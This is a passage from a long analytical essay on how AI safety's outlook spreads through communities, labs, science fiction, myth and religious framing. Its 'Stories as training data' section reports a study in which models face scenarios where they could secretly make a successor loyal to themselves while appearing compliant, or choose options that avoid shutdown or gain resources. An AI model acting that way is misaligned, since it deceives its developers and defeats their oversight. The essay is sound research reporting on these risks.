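Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in this movement and now criticises it, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit explains half or less of why the leading laboratories exist, and that without these ideas "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". The first claim is plausible for the early years, when AGI had no obvious market. The second is harder to accept, because researchers had wanted to build generally intelligent machines since the 1950s, and somebody would have tried once computing power became cheap. The ideas do more to explain why these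 particular people started early and talked about extinction while raising money than how the companies later grew so large, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied much of the capital for that growth.

### How a field teaches its newcomers

Most people who now work on AI safety never attended a Singularity Summit. They learned the outlook from an established community with its own epistemic culture, the set of habits, tools and institutions through which a field decides what counts as knowledge. Karin Knorr Cetina developed the concept by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who have very different ideas of what makes a result convincing. Kruse and Silvast note that, in this account, epistemic cultures are dynamic. Every field has one, so finding one in AI safety does not count against the field's conclusions.

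Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied the concept in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that effective altruists, people concerned about existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one community, which reproduces itself through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, and then looked at who did the work it supported. She also interviewed people in the field, and Princeton University's *CITP Seminar* describes a companion study of alignment researchers' daily work.

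Online community-building includes career advice as well as discussion. A student who worries about AI can find 80,000 Hours, which recommends careers working on important, solvable and neglected problems. Its job board has listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk. Campus groups and forums offer company and a shared reading list. Ahmed names Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Novels also drew some people in. Ahmed often met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they did not really identify with the movement but liked the community. Many seemed to be looking for somewhere to discuss these subjects without ridicule.

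Newcomers also learn how to argue. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of interviews with people around the Berkeley AI safety scene, describes a writer called Adrian who thinks in parables and free association. Before posting on LessWrong, he restructures each draft and adds citations and explicit arguments, because he expects rationalists to dismiss it otherwise. A university would have taught him much the same, and being made to give reasons is hardly indoctrination. But his revisions also hide from readers that his ideas began as hunches.

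Forecasting teaches people to attach probabilities to events that have never happened. The habit goes back at least to Good, who wrote in 1965 that estimating such probabilities was one of the main difficulties in his subject. He was a Bayesian, who started from a personal degree of belief and adjusted it as evidence came in. A belief that starts at zero can never be adjusted, and according to Gizmodo's extract from Barrat's book, Good therefore gave even the existence of God a small positive probability. A newcomer who accepts this rule can no longer dismiss AI catastrophe as absurd and has to name a number. Ahmed worries that the community's own polling organisations then produce statistics that journalists and officials repeat. The numbers do at least make disagreement visible, which a vague statement of concern would not.

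Research papers often appear first as forum posts, without peer review, and Ahmed found that people build on each other's work very quickly because they think the matter is urgent. Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers gives a rough idea of how much checking takes place. Nine of the papers substantively discussed the limits or remaining risks of their results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the study cannot give a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval for independent checking runs from zero to 28%. It also had no comparison group, and plenty of ordinary machine-learning papers would probably lack such checks too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own ecosystem, the field avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost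 some of academia's strengths.

Prize competitions have been used both to recruit people to this outlook and to test it. One 2022 contest offered $20,000 for short arguments to persuade policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers that AI safety matters. The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, from the same year, offered up to $1.5 million for work that would substantially change the fund's own estimates in either direction. FTX went bankrupt before the contest finished, but Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, held a similar one in 2023. Both first prizes went to essays that challenged part of the usual case for alarm. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI soon, and the other that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities. The choice of winners suggests that the community wanted more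 than confirmation of its beliefs, though a funder still decided which questions were worth the money.

Ahmed and colleagues describe these institutions well, but the design of their study limits what they can conclude about belief. They started from the grants of one committed funder, so the people they found were likely to look like a single community. They did not measure anyone's views before and after joining, and they had no comparison group, such as AI ethics researchers, who also have favourite books, funders and conferences. They were not neutral observers either. Ahmed speaks of the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety, and the paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI whose contributors helped review each other's work. One of the editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers of such papers had called them too negative or too generalising.

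Other evidence suggests a looser community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which drew on interviews with 17 people in the field, found more disagreement than outsiders tend to assume, even though all 17 already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Some of the money also went to people with no particular commitment. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching, and that some of them saw it as just another grant.

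### Life inside a laboratory

People who join a frontier laboratory get access to models that the public has not seen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that laboratory staff work with new models weeks before release and see early training results months before. It contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI as a better search engine, with an Anthropic data scientist, who watches it improve all day and spends evenings and weekends with similar people, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Both characters are composites, so the article illustrates how the two experiences differ but does not show how common either is.

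The writer Jasmine Sun has spent more time with such people than most reporters. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations in which she asked laboratory researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said that they had no idea and that few jobs might be left, whether they were libertarian, left-wing or uninterested in politics, and whatever else they believed about AI. Agreement among people with such different values suggests that they are not all repeating one ideology. But they live in the same city, work in the same industry and see the same models, and Sun thinks their communities are insular enough that they misjudge what other people want from the future.

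Friends and colleagues influence newcomers in different directions. Sun says that "doomer" has become an insult in the wider technology industry for people who lack ambition and would have blocked the industrial revolution, and she worries that this steers impressionable young people away from safety work. A newcomer who wants to fit in may therefore learn either to fear extinction or to laugh at that fear, depending on which house in San Francisco they are in. Torres has contacts at DeepMind who work on specific problems and reject the grand vision altogether.

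Newcomers can encounter a sense of mission before their first day of work. Someone who finds a post through a job board for reducing existential risk has already been told that the job matters to all of humanity. Ahmed describes a "hero narrative" in which staff ask how history will remember them, sometimes while earning around $400,000 a year. Some people in the field want shared values to count for more in hiring. When three people left a forecasting organisation to launch an AI start-up, *casebash's Shortform* called it "a massive burning of the commons". The post argued that such organisations benefit from employing people with varied opinions, but only if those less worried about AI do not use what they learn to speed up its development. An employer who followed this advice would end up with staff who agree more, whether or not the evidence supported their views.

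People can read the canon without coming to believe it. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke describes an entire adult life spent on the fringes of this world, including years on LessWrong and reading all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collection of more than a million words on rationality. Goedecke considers the believers sincere and thinks the recent behaviour of AI agents vindicates many of their early worries. But the conclusion still seems "too silly to credit", and Goedecke trusts a strong intuition over a clever argument when the two conflict.

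### Evidence, selection or socialisation?

Laboratory staff may believe that AI will transform or end civilisation because they see more evidence than other people do. Alternatively, people who already believe it may be more likely to take these jobs, or colleagues may persuade newcomers. In *aog's Shortform*, aog suspects the last explanation because opinions on AGI look "suspiciously correlated", as if spread through social networks instead of through independent reasoning. But aog adds that this is normal, and that new worldviews often need a group of people to develop them.

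Selection can produce a large gap between the beliefs of laboratory staff and those of other AI researchers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion and that they are three times as likely as the others to join a frontier laboratory. Then 56% of recruits will expect one on their first day.

The explanations make different predictions about people who move in or out of the laboratories, or who change their minds late in their careers.

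| Explanation | New hires | Leavers | Late converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Grow more worried after using unreleased models | Stay worried unless new results point the other way | Change their minds after striking results, even outside the laboratories |
| Selection | Arrive worried and change little | Keep the views they had before joining | Are rare, and convert before taking a job in the field |
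| Socialisation | Move towards the view of their own team, whichever models they use | Worry less if they also leave the social circle | Follow friends, students or colleagues who converted earlier |

Little of the available evidence about hires and leavers helps to distinguish between these explanations. Jacob Coxon was plainly worried when he left Anthropic, but his resignation post does not show what he believed before he joined either of the two laboratories where he worked. Departures also change the group that stays behind. If the most alarmed people resign in protest, the remaining staff will look calmer than the full group the company hired, and if doubters leave out of boredom or embarrassment, the rest will look more united. Socialisation evidently has limits, since the three forecasters who founded a start-up had worked among worried people and still did not act as those colleagues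 wished.

Late converts are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind because of recent language models and because he realised that digital systems can share what they learn by copying it. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, had known the arguments for years but took them seriously only after ChatGPT appeared. Selection cannot explain either case, since both men had made their careers long before they held these views. Both changed their minds soon after a visible jump in what AI could do, which fits the evidence explanation.

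Hinton and Bengio are still a poor sample of converts, because they are known partly for converting. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and had comparable expertise, watched the same progress from inside Meta and was not persuaded. Social influence could also have played some part, since by 2023 both Hinton and Bengio knew many people who had been worried for years. Yudkowsky's reversal, two decades earlier, came after he rethought an argument, not after he saw a new machine. "Evidence" therefore has to include reasoning as well as demonstrations, which makes it harder to separate from persuasion by colleagues, since a colleague can persuade someone by explaining a sound argument.

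The gap between laboratory and academic opinion fits all three explanations equally well, because laboratories get earlier access to new models, attract believers and surround them with like-minded colleagues. To separate these causes, researchers would have to survey recruits before they start, after a year and after they leave, and record which models they had used. A better test would give randomly chosen sceptical academics the same early access without the job or the colleagues. If they became as worried as laboratory staff, selection and socialisation could not explain the change.

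## What part do science fiction and myth play?

Novels helped draw some newcomers into AI safety, and people at the top of the industry read them too. Dario Amodei took the title *Machines of Loving Grace* from a poem by Richard Brautigan. Near the end of the essay he discusses one of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs largely run a rich and peaceful society. He opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film *Contact*. According to the magazine Nautilus, Jeff Bezos also cites the Culture novels, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has cited Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. I. J. Good noted in 1965 that hardly anyone outside science fiction had discussed an ultraintelligent machine as humanity's last invention, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

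Favourite novels are weak evidence that the industry's hopes and fears are science fiction taken literally, as critics sometimes conclude. Computing is full of people who grew up on these books, yet the surveys found that few AI researchers think extinction likely. To show that fiction shaped the outlook, someone would have to trace how it influenced particular people and their work.

### What AI researchers read

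Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. Their pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, identifies six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and modelling possible futures. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of each.

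Fiction occasionally affected the research itself. A specialist in network technology recalled that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* had made the team want a cooler interface, though it did not supply their research ideas. Another interviewee, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, thought reading Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Shared reading can also mark who belongs to a group. A major British AI centre named two of its communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this to mean she ought to read them.

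Many interviewees brought up *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* when they explained their work to the public, often to say why it was nothing like that. Some used fiction to think about ethics. One found Andrei Tarkovsky's films more useful than philosophy for thinking about minds, and another credited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with cultivating ethical self-awareness. Researchers also pictured the societies that their work might lead to, drawing on Banks's Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and, as a model for life after work, the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists. This use comes closest to apocalyptic and epochal framings, but none of Dillon's examples of it is a story about extinction.

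Dillon found that claims that a story directly gave a scientist an idea are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite, the usual example, in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. A space elevator in Clarke's fiction did inspire Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who spent six months with scientists at a US national laboratory trying, without success, to design a way to haul things into space. The clearest link between fiction and apocalyptic or epochal ideas about AI is probably Vernor Vinge, who wrote novels as well as the 1993 lecture on the singularity. His novella *True Names* influenced people working on virtual reality.

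The study relied on the memories of twenty people in one country, so it can't show how common any of these influences is. It also didn't compare the views of keen science-fiction readers with those of other researchers, which would be the obvious way to test whether fiction makes people expect an apocalypse. Documents from the time are more reliable than memories. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, to argue that reading literature influenced his life and work.

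### Golems, monsters and a broom

Researchers' predictions resemble much older stories, whether or not the researchers have read them. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and sorted the main themes into four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
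|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control links each hope to its fear. A machine that can do all the work brings ease if people direct it and obsolescence if they don't. Both outcomes follow from the same supposed power, which may be one reason so many insiders expect either salvation or ruin. Insiders' statements fit the scheme easily. The 150-year lifespan Amodei describes belongs under immortality, the researchers who told Jasmine Sun that few jobs might be left were describing obsolescence, and OpenAI's founders feared that somebody else would achieve dominance. But the categories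 are so broad that almost any large prediction about AI would fit one of them, so the fit is weak evidence of where the predictions came from.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts, traces stories about intelligent machines back to the *Iliad*, in which intelligent golden attendants faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. Medieval legends credited scholars such as Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question, but these tales ended in mishaps and the head's destruction.

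Three later stories come up often in arguments about AI, and each describes a different failure. In the Jewish legend of the golem, as Melissa Weininger retells it, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague forms a giant out of river mud in 1580 to protect a community that faces expulsion and violence, and brings it to life by reciting the secret names of God. In many versions the golem later runs out of control, and the rabbi has to turn it back into clay. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a living creature and abandons it, and the creature takes revenge. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, expands that revenge into a general revolt that destroys the masters, and *The Terminator* has much the same plot. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, can't remember the spell that stops it, and almost drowns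 because the broom keeps doing what he asked.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the broom from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to explain a problem in control engineering. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may not find out that they should switch it off until it is too late. He then gave the example of a bottle factory run by a program to maximise output. The program could bankrupt the factory's owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also cited real programs that played draughts (checkers) and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could already beat the people who had programmed them.

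Four years later Wiener named a book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, after the Prague legend, and in it he called the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem". The comparison let him discuss creation by God, by people and by machines as one subject. He also used it to joke about patronage. The rabbi in the legend had won over the Emperor Rudolf, and Wiener wrote that a modern inventor who proved useful to a computer company could "cast black spells from now till doomsday, without the least personal risk".

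Wiener relied more on W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to illustrate the danger itself. In the story, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after their son dies in a factory accident. Wiener wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included its side's survival.

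Modern alignment researchers worry about much the same thing as Wiener. The tales of the broom and the paw illustrate his argument but don't support it. He argues that a fast machine with a badly specified goal can produce a result that nobody wanted. The argument's weak point also concerns engineering, because today's language models usually work out what a vague request means, which the broom could not do. But training still rewards whatever developers manage to measure, which may differ from what they intended.

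### The case against fictional evidence

People who worry about AI often object when someone brings up a film. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this the fallacy of "generalization from fictional evidence". Novelists invent and select events to serve the story, so drawing conclusions from novels is like drawing them from an opinion poll with made-up respondents.

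Fiction is a poor guide to the future of AI partly because a storyteller has to settle on one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over several. Each detail that makes the story more vivid also makes it less probable. Films also give people a starting point that is hard to abandon. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* will ask how real AI might differ from it, even though no facts about real AI justify starting there.

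Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a "good-story bias". People get much of their picture of the future from entertainment, so they probably overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that are fun to watch. A disaster that killed everyone quickly and without warning would have no hero and no struggle. Films rarely show such an event, so audiences may find it less plausible than a war in which humans defeat the robots. Vinge, as a novelist, similarly found it hard to set stories after the singularity, because ordinary readers could not understand the most important characters.

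Good-story bias, the tendency to overrate scenarios that make good stories, makes it less likely that fears of extinction simply come from films. Films should lead people to expect malicious, human-shaped machines and a battle that humans win, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe a machine that is indifferent to people, and perhaps no battle at all. But other parts of the outlook do resemble good drama, including the short deadline, the few experts who see what everyone else has missed, and the single contest that decides everything. Good-story bias is as much a reason to doubt these as it is to doubt killer robots. People may also underrate a future in which AI spreads unevenly through hospitals and tax offices for forty years, because it would make a dull film.

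A resemblance to fiction isn't evidence against a forecast either. Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon roughly a century before anyone made one, and there are now so many stories about AI that any outcome would resemble some of them.

Scientists who want to reach the public can hardly avoid films. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of *Transcendence*, a thriller about an uploaded mind, to argue in a newspaper that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history". The Royal Society report quotes their article as an example of extreme hopes for AI. It warns that exaggerated hopes and fears can misinform debate and affect research, funding and regulation, but concludes that controlling public narratives would be neither achievable nor desirable.

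### What stories help people notice

Stories can help people notice what might happen, even if they are worthless as predictions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this with 45 participants in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025). Each participant filled in a form about the likely uses, benefits and harms of a consumer AI health product, such as a stress monitor. One group began straight away. Another first read short AI-generated stories in which such a product helped or hurt someone, and a third discussed stories of this kind with simulated experts before starting the form.

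The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, three types (damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. Participants who discussed stories spread their answers much more widely, and only they mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

Zhao and colleagues measured this spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all answers fall into one category and rises as they spread more evenly over more categories. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 after reading and 3.70 after reading and discussion. An entropy of 2.33 corresponds to five equally popular categories, and 3.70 to thirteen. The entropy of the benefits people named also rose, from 2.41 to 3.87, so the stories did not simply make people more pessimistic.

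The study was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately on how to categorize them. The discussion group also received extra prompting from the simulated experts. No group received a plain list of the 17 harms, which might have worked just as well. People who name more harms may also be no better at picking the ones that will matter.

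The stories in this experiment were also only five sentences long and were about ordinary patients and carers. A story about the end of the world is very different, and could just as easily narrow people's thinking by fixing one sequence of events in their minds.

### Between forecast and fiction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four colleagues in April 2025. It is the best-known long story about the near future of AI, and is part thriller, part research report. A fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and builds a series of models, each of which does more of the work of building the next. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and solves enough of the alignment problem for people to survive, although a very small group ends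 up with most of the power. Supplements explain the estimates behind the plot, and Kokotajlo's team ran war games to explore how governments and companies might react.

The scenario's claims have dates, like a forecast's, and readers have been checking them against events ever since. But like a novel, it can tell only one version of events at a time. The team set the story in the year they considered the single most likely for the breakthrough. Their median estimates were somewhat later, but a title has no room for that distinction. A long chain of plausible events can also seem much more probable than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance.

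A list of probabilities avoids this problem but leaves out how events connect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030 and a 10% chance that people will lose control of it. These numbers don't show whether the first event would cause the second, who would notice, or what they could still do. Turning the forecast into a story requires deciding what each participant knows and wants at every stage, which makes gaps in the reasoning hard to hide. A sceptical reader can also point to the specific month when a real government would have stepped in, which is more useful than replying with a lower percentage.

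Writing the story can also reveal problems that a list of risks would miss. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) quotes a passage in which the model Agent-4 has to design its successor, Agent-5, and faces the problem of aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4. However, a good scenario doesn't necessarily change minds. In Field's small experiment, Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario had no measurable effect on AI experts' beliefs.

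### Stories as training data

Tice and colleagues quoted the passage because they had used it to produce a test question for language models. The model has to imagine designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values while appearing to comply.

The test was part of an experiment on whether stories about AI affect AI. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training text includes many novels, film summaries, news reports and safety papers about AI. When a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model draws on this material to predict how an AI assistant would behave. If the AIs in the training text mostly deceive people and seize power, the model may become more likely to do the same. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

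To test it, Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The models differed mainly in what their training data contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most documents about AI, including those about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faced a serious choice. The AI acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Existing language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents in many styles, including research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

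The team then presented 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training data about AI | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the documents covered | Misaligned choices in held-back scenarios |
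|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-back scenarios. Bad examples had a much smaller effect. Each scenario had two options, so picking the misaligned one 51% of the time is about what you would expect from chance. In the held-back scenarios, the bad examples made no difference. The result for the filtered model is harder to interpret because the filter removed friendly and neutral writing about AI as well as the frightening kind.

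Developers normally follow pretraining with further training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The team gave all four models the same further training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But some models given the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining stayed more misaligned.

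This is a poor reason to ask novelists or safety researchers to stop describing dangerous AI. Many of the documents that worked best showed an AI considering the bad option and then rejecting it, and a model can't learn that from texts in which AI is never tempted.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world, and these models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. The team had the resources to train each version only once, and they did not use the reinforcement learning methods that frontier laboratories now rely on. They had also generated the synthetic documents from the test scenarios, so the drop to 9% partly reflects training tailored to the test. The 6% in the held-back scenarios is better evidence, although these scenarios had the same format.

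Engineers can nevertheless now vary the narratives a model learns from and measure the effect. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer would not have to retrain a model from scratch. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Other teams have begun to use fiction in similar ways. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws on more than 700 works, from Ursula Le Guin's novels to popular science books, to test and improve the behaviour of robots. For some of the alignment experiments, Tice and colleagues obtained hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI from a group called Hyperstition, whose name is a term for a fiction that makes itself come true.

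## Is this outlook a religion in secular form?

Some critics trace this outlook to a source older than science fiction, the Jewish and Christian expectation that God will soon end the present world and replace it with a better one. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, desire for a new, heavenly world, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books by Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions influenced a founder of DeepMind, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University.

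### Geraci's comparison

In ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, evil forces make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat them and give the faithful glorified bodies in an eternal kingdom. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that for Moravec and Kurzweil the problem is the human body. Because of it, people learn slowly, forget quickly and eventually die. Moravec calls death a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Both men expect technology to solve this by copying, or uploading, human minds into machines. Uploaded minds would live indefinitely in virtual worlds and could even recreate the dead as detailed simulations. Intelligence would eventually spread through the cosmos until, as Kurzweil puts it, the universe wakes up.

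God has no role in this story, but Geraci thinks evolution takes the place of a divine plan, because both authors treat the outcome as inevitable. Kurzweil acknowledges the resemblance. He has called the project a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion.

Geraci also claims that these hopes result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. The resemblance alone can't establish this, since people who dread illness and death could imagine a world free of them without any religious influence. His better evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto followers find sacred power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. This suggests that local religion affects what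 people hope for from machines. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci asked for much more data.

The other half of Geraci's thesis concerns money and standing. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), a book that shares its title with his earlier article, he argues that the vision promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a national nanotechnology programme, and a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. Singularity University, which taught from Kurzweil's books, opened on a NASA campus with money from Google and had more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places.

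These examples show that powerful people listened, but not how much what they heard affected their decisions. Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with getting Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but he does not separate their influence from that of ordinary hopes for industry and medicine. He also counts a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as a sign of growing credibility, although most of its contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, many people there said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

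The three elements fit people at today's AI labs less well than they fit Kurzweil. Evan Hubinger's warning of extinction includes no heavenly world or new bodies. Dario Amodei hopes for a much better world and much longer lives, but in the future he describes, people keep their bodies and still need hospitals.

### Wider versions of the charge

The anthropologist Beth Singler extended the comparison to fear as well as hope. She attended a British conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, suffering and other human limits, and followed discussions on LessWrong. She describes the transhumanists as an example of existential hope and the LessWrong participants as an example of existential despair, and argues that anxiety underlies both. When she told people at the conference that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God,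 they strongly denied it.

Her main example from LessWrong is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the user Roko posted in 2010. Roko proposed that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Other users compared the basilisk to the God of their Sunday schools and to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because disbelief risks an infinite loss.

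The basilisk, with its judge, sin of omission and eternal punishment, is about as close to religion as the forum's ideas get. But it poorly represents the usual argument about extinction, in which the machine is indifferent to people and does not judge them. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of respondents held no religious views, though only 30% came from non-religious families. Most had therefore grown up around some religious tradition and could have absorbed its patterns, but the survey can't show whether they did.

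In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing, quotes Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns" and asks who "we" are. He argues that Geraci leaves out race and the long history in which Christian Europe defined itself against Islam. The medieval monk Joachim of Fiore, for example, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus later held views derived from Joachim's. For Ali, the "world" that seems about to end is a world order dominated by white Westerners, and talk of existential risk is a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for preserving that order.

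Ali is right that a small, unrepresentative group does much of the talking about humanity's future, and it may overlook what others would count as a catastrophe. His claim about strategy needs different evidence, such as signs that people raise the alarm when white dominance is under pressure rather than when AI advances. Extinction would also kill the people the present order serves worst, so they have as much reason as anyone to want to know whether the warning is correct.

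In the mid-twentieth century, the political philosopher Eric Voegelin made another version of the charge. He accused modern political movements, including Marxism and fascism, of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", which means trying to engineer the end of history in this world instead of leaving it to God. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) applied the phrase to both Silicon Valley's hopes and its fears, because in both a few initiates believe they are overseeing the last judgment. He also quotes Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who finds it "kind of silly" that people expect AI to bring either heaven or death, with nothing in between.

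Voegelin's idea fits people who claim to know where history is going. An executive who believes destiny has chosen his company fits it better than a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance, since the researcher thinks extinction probably won't happen.

The most widely disputed version comes from Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, they coined that acronym in 2023 for seven overlapping movements:

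- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a technological singularity
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space
- the rationalist community
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* addresses how AGI became a dominant goal. It traces the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which also promised to improve humanity by redesigning it.

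Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that a critic can discredit any view by grouping it arbitrarily with bad ones. The TESCREAL grouping is not entirely arbitrary, because the movements share members, funders and ideas, and Yudkowsky himself moved from singularitarian enthusiasm to warnings about AI. Globaia, which publishes a summary of the paper, notes that the paper's claim is about ideologies, not everyone associated with them. The label is therefore somewhat useful for intellectual history, but much less useful for predicting what someone thinks should happen next, because it covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it.

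### The debunking argument

None of these comparisons shows by itself that the predictions are wrong. Geraci says that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible". Other writers do draw a conclusion about truth, or at least about how seriously to take the warnings. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that their similarity to earlier prophecies makes them "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties. Written out in steps, the argument is:

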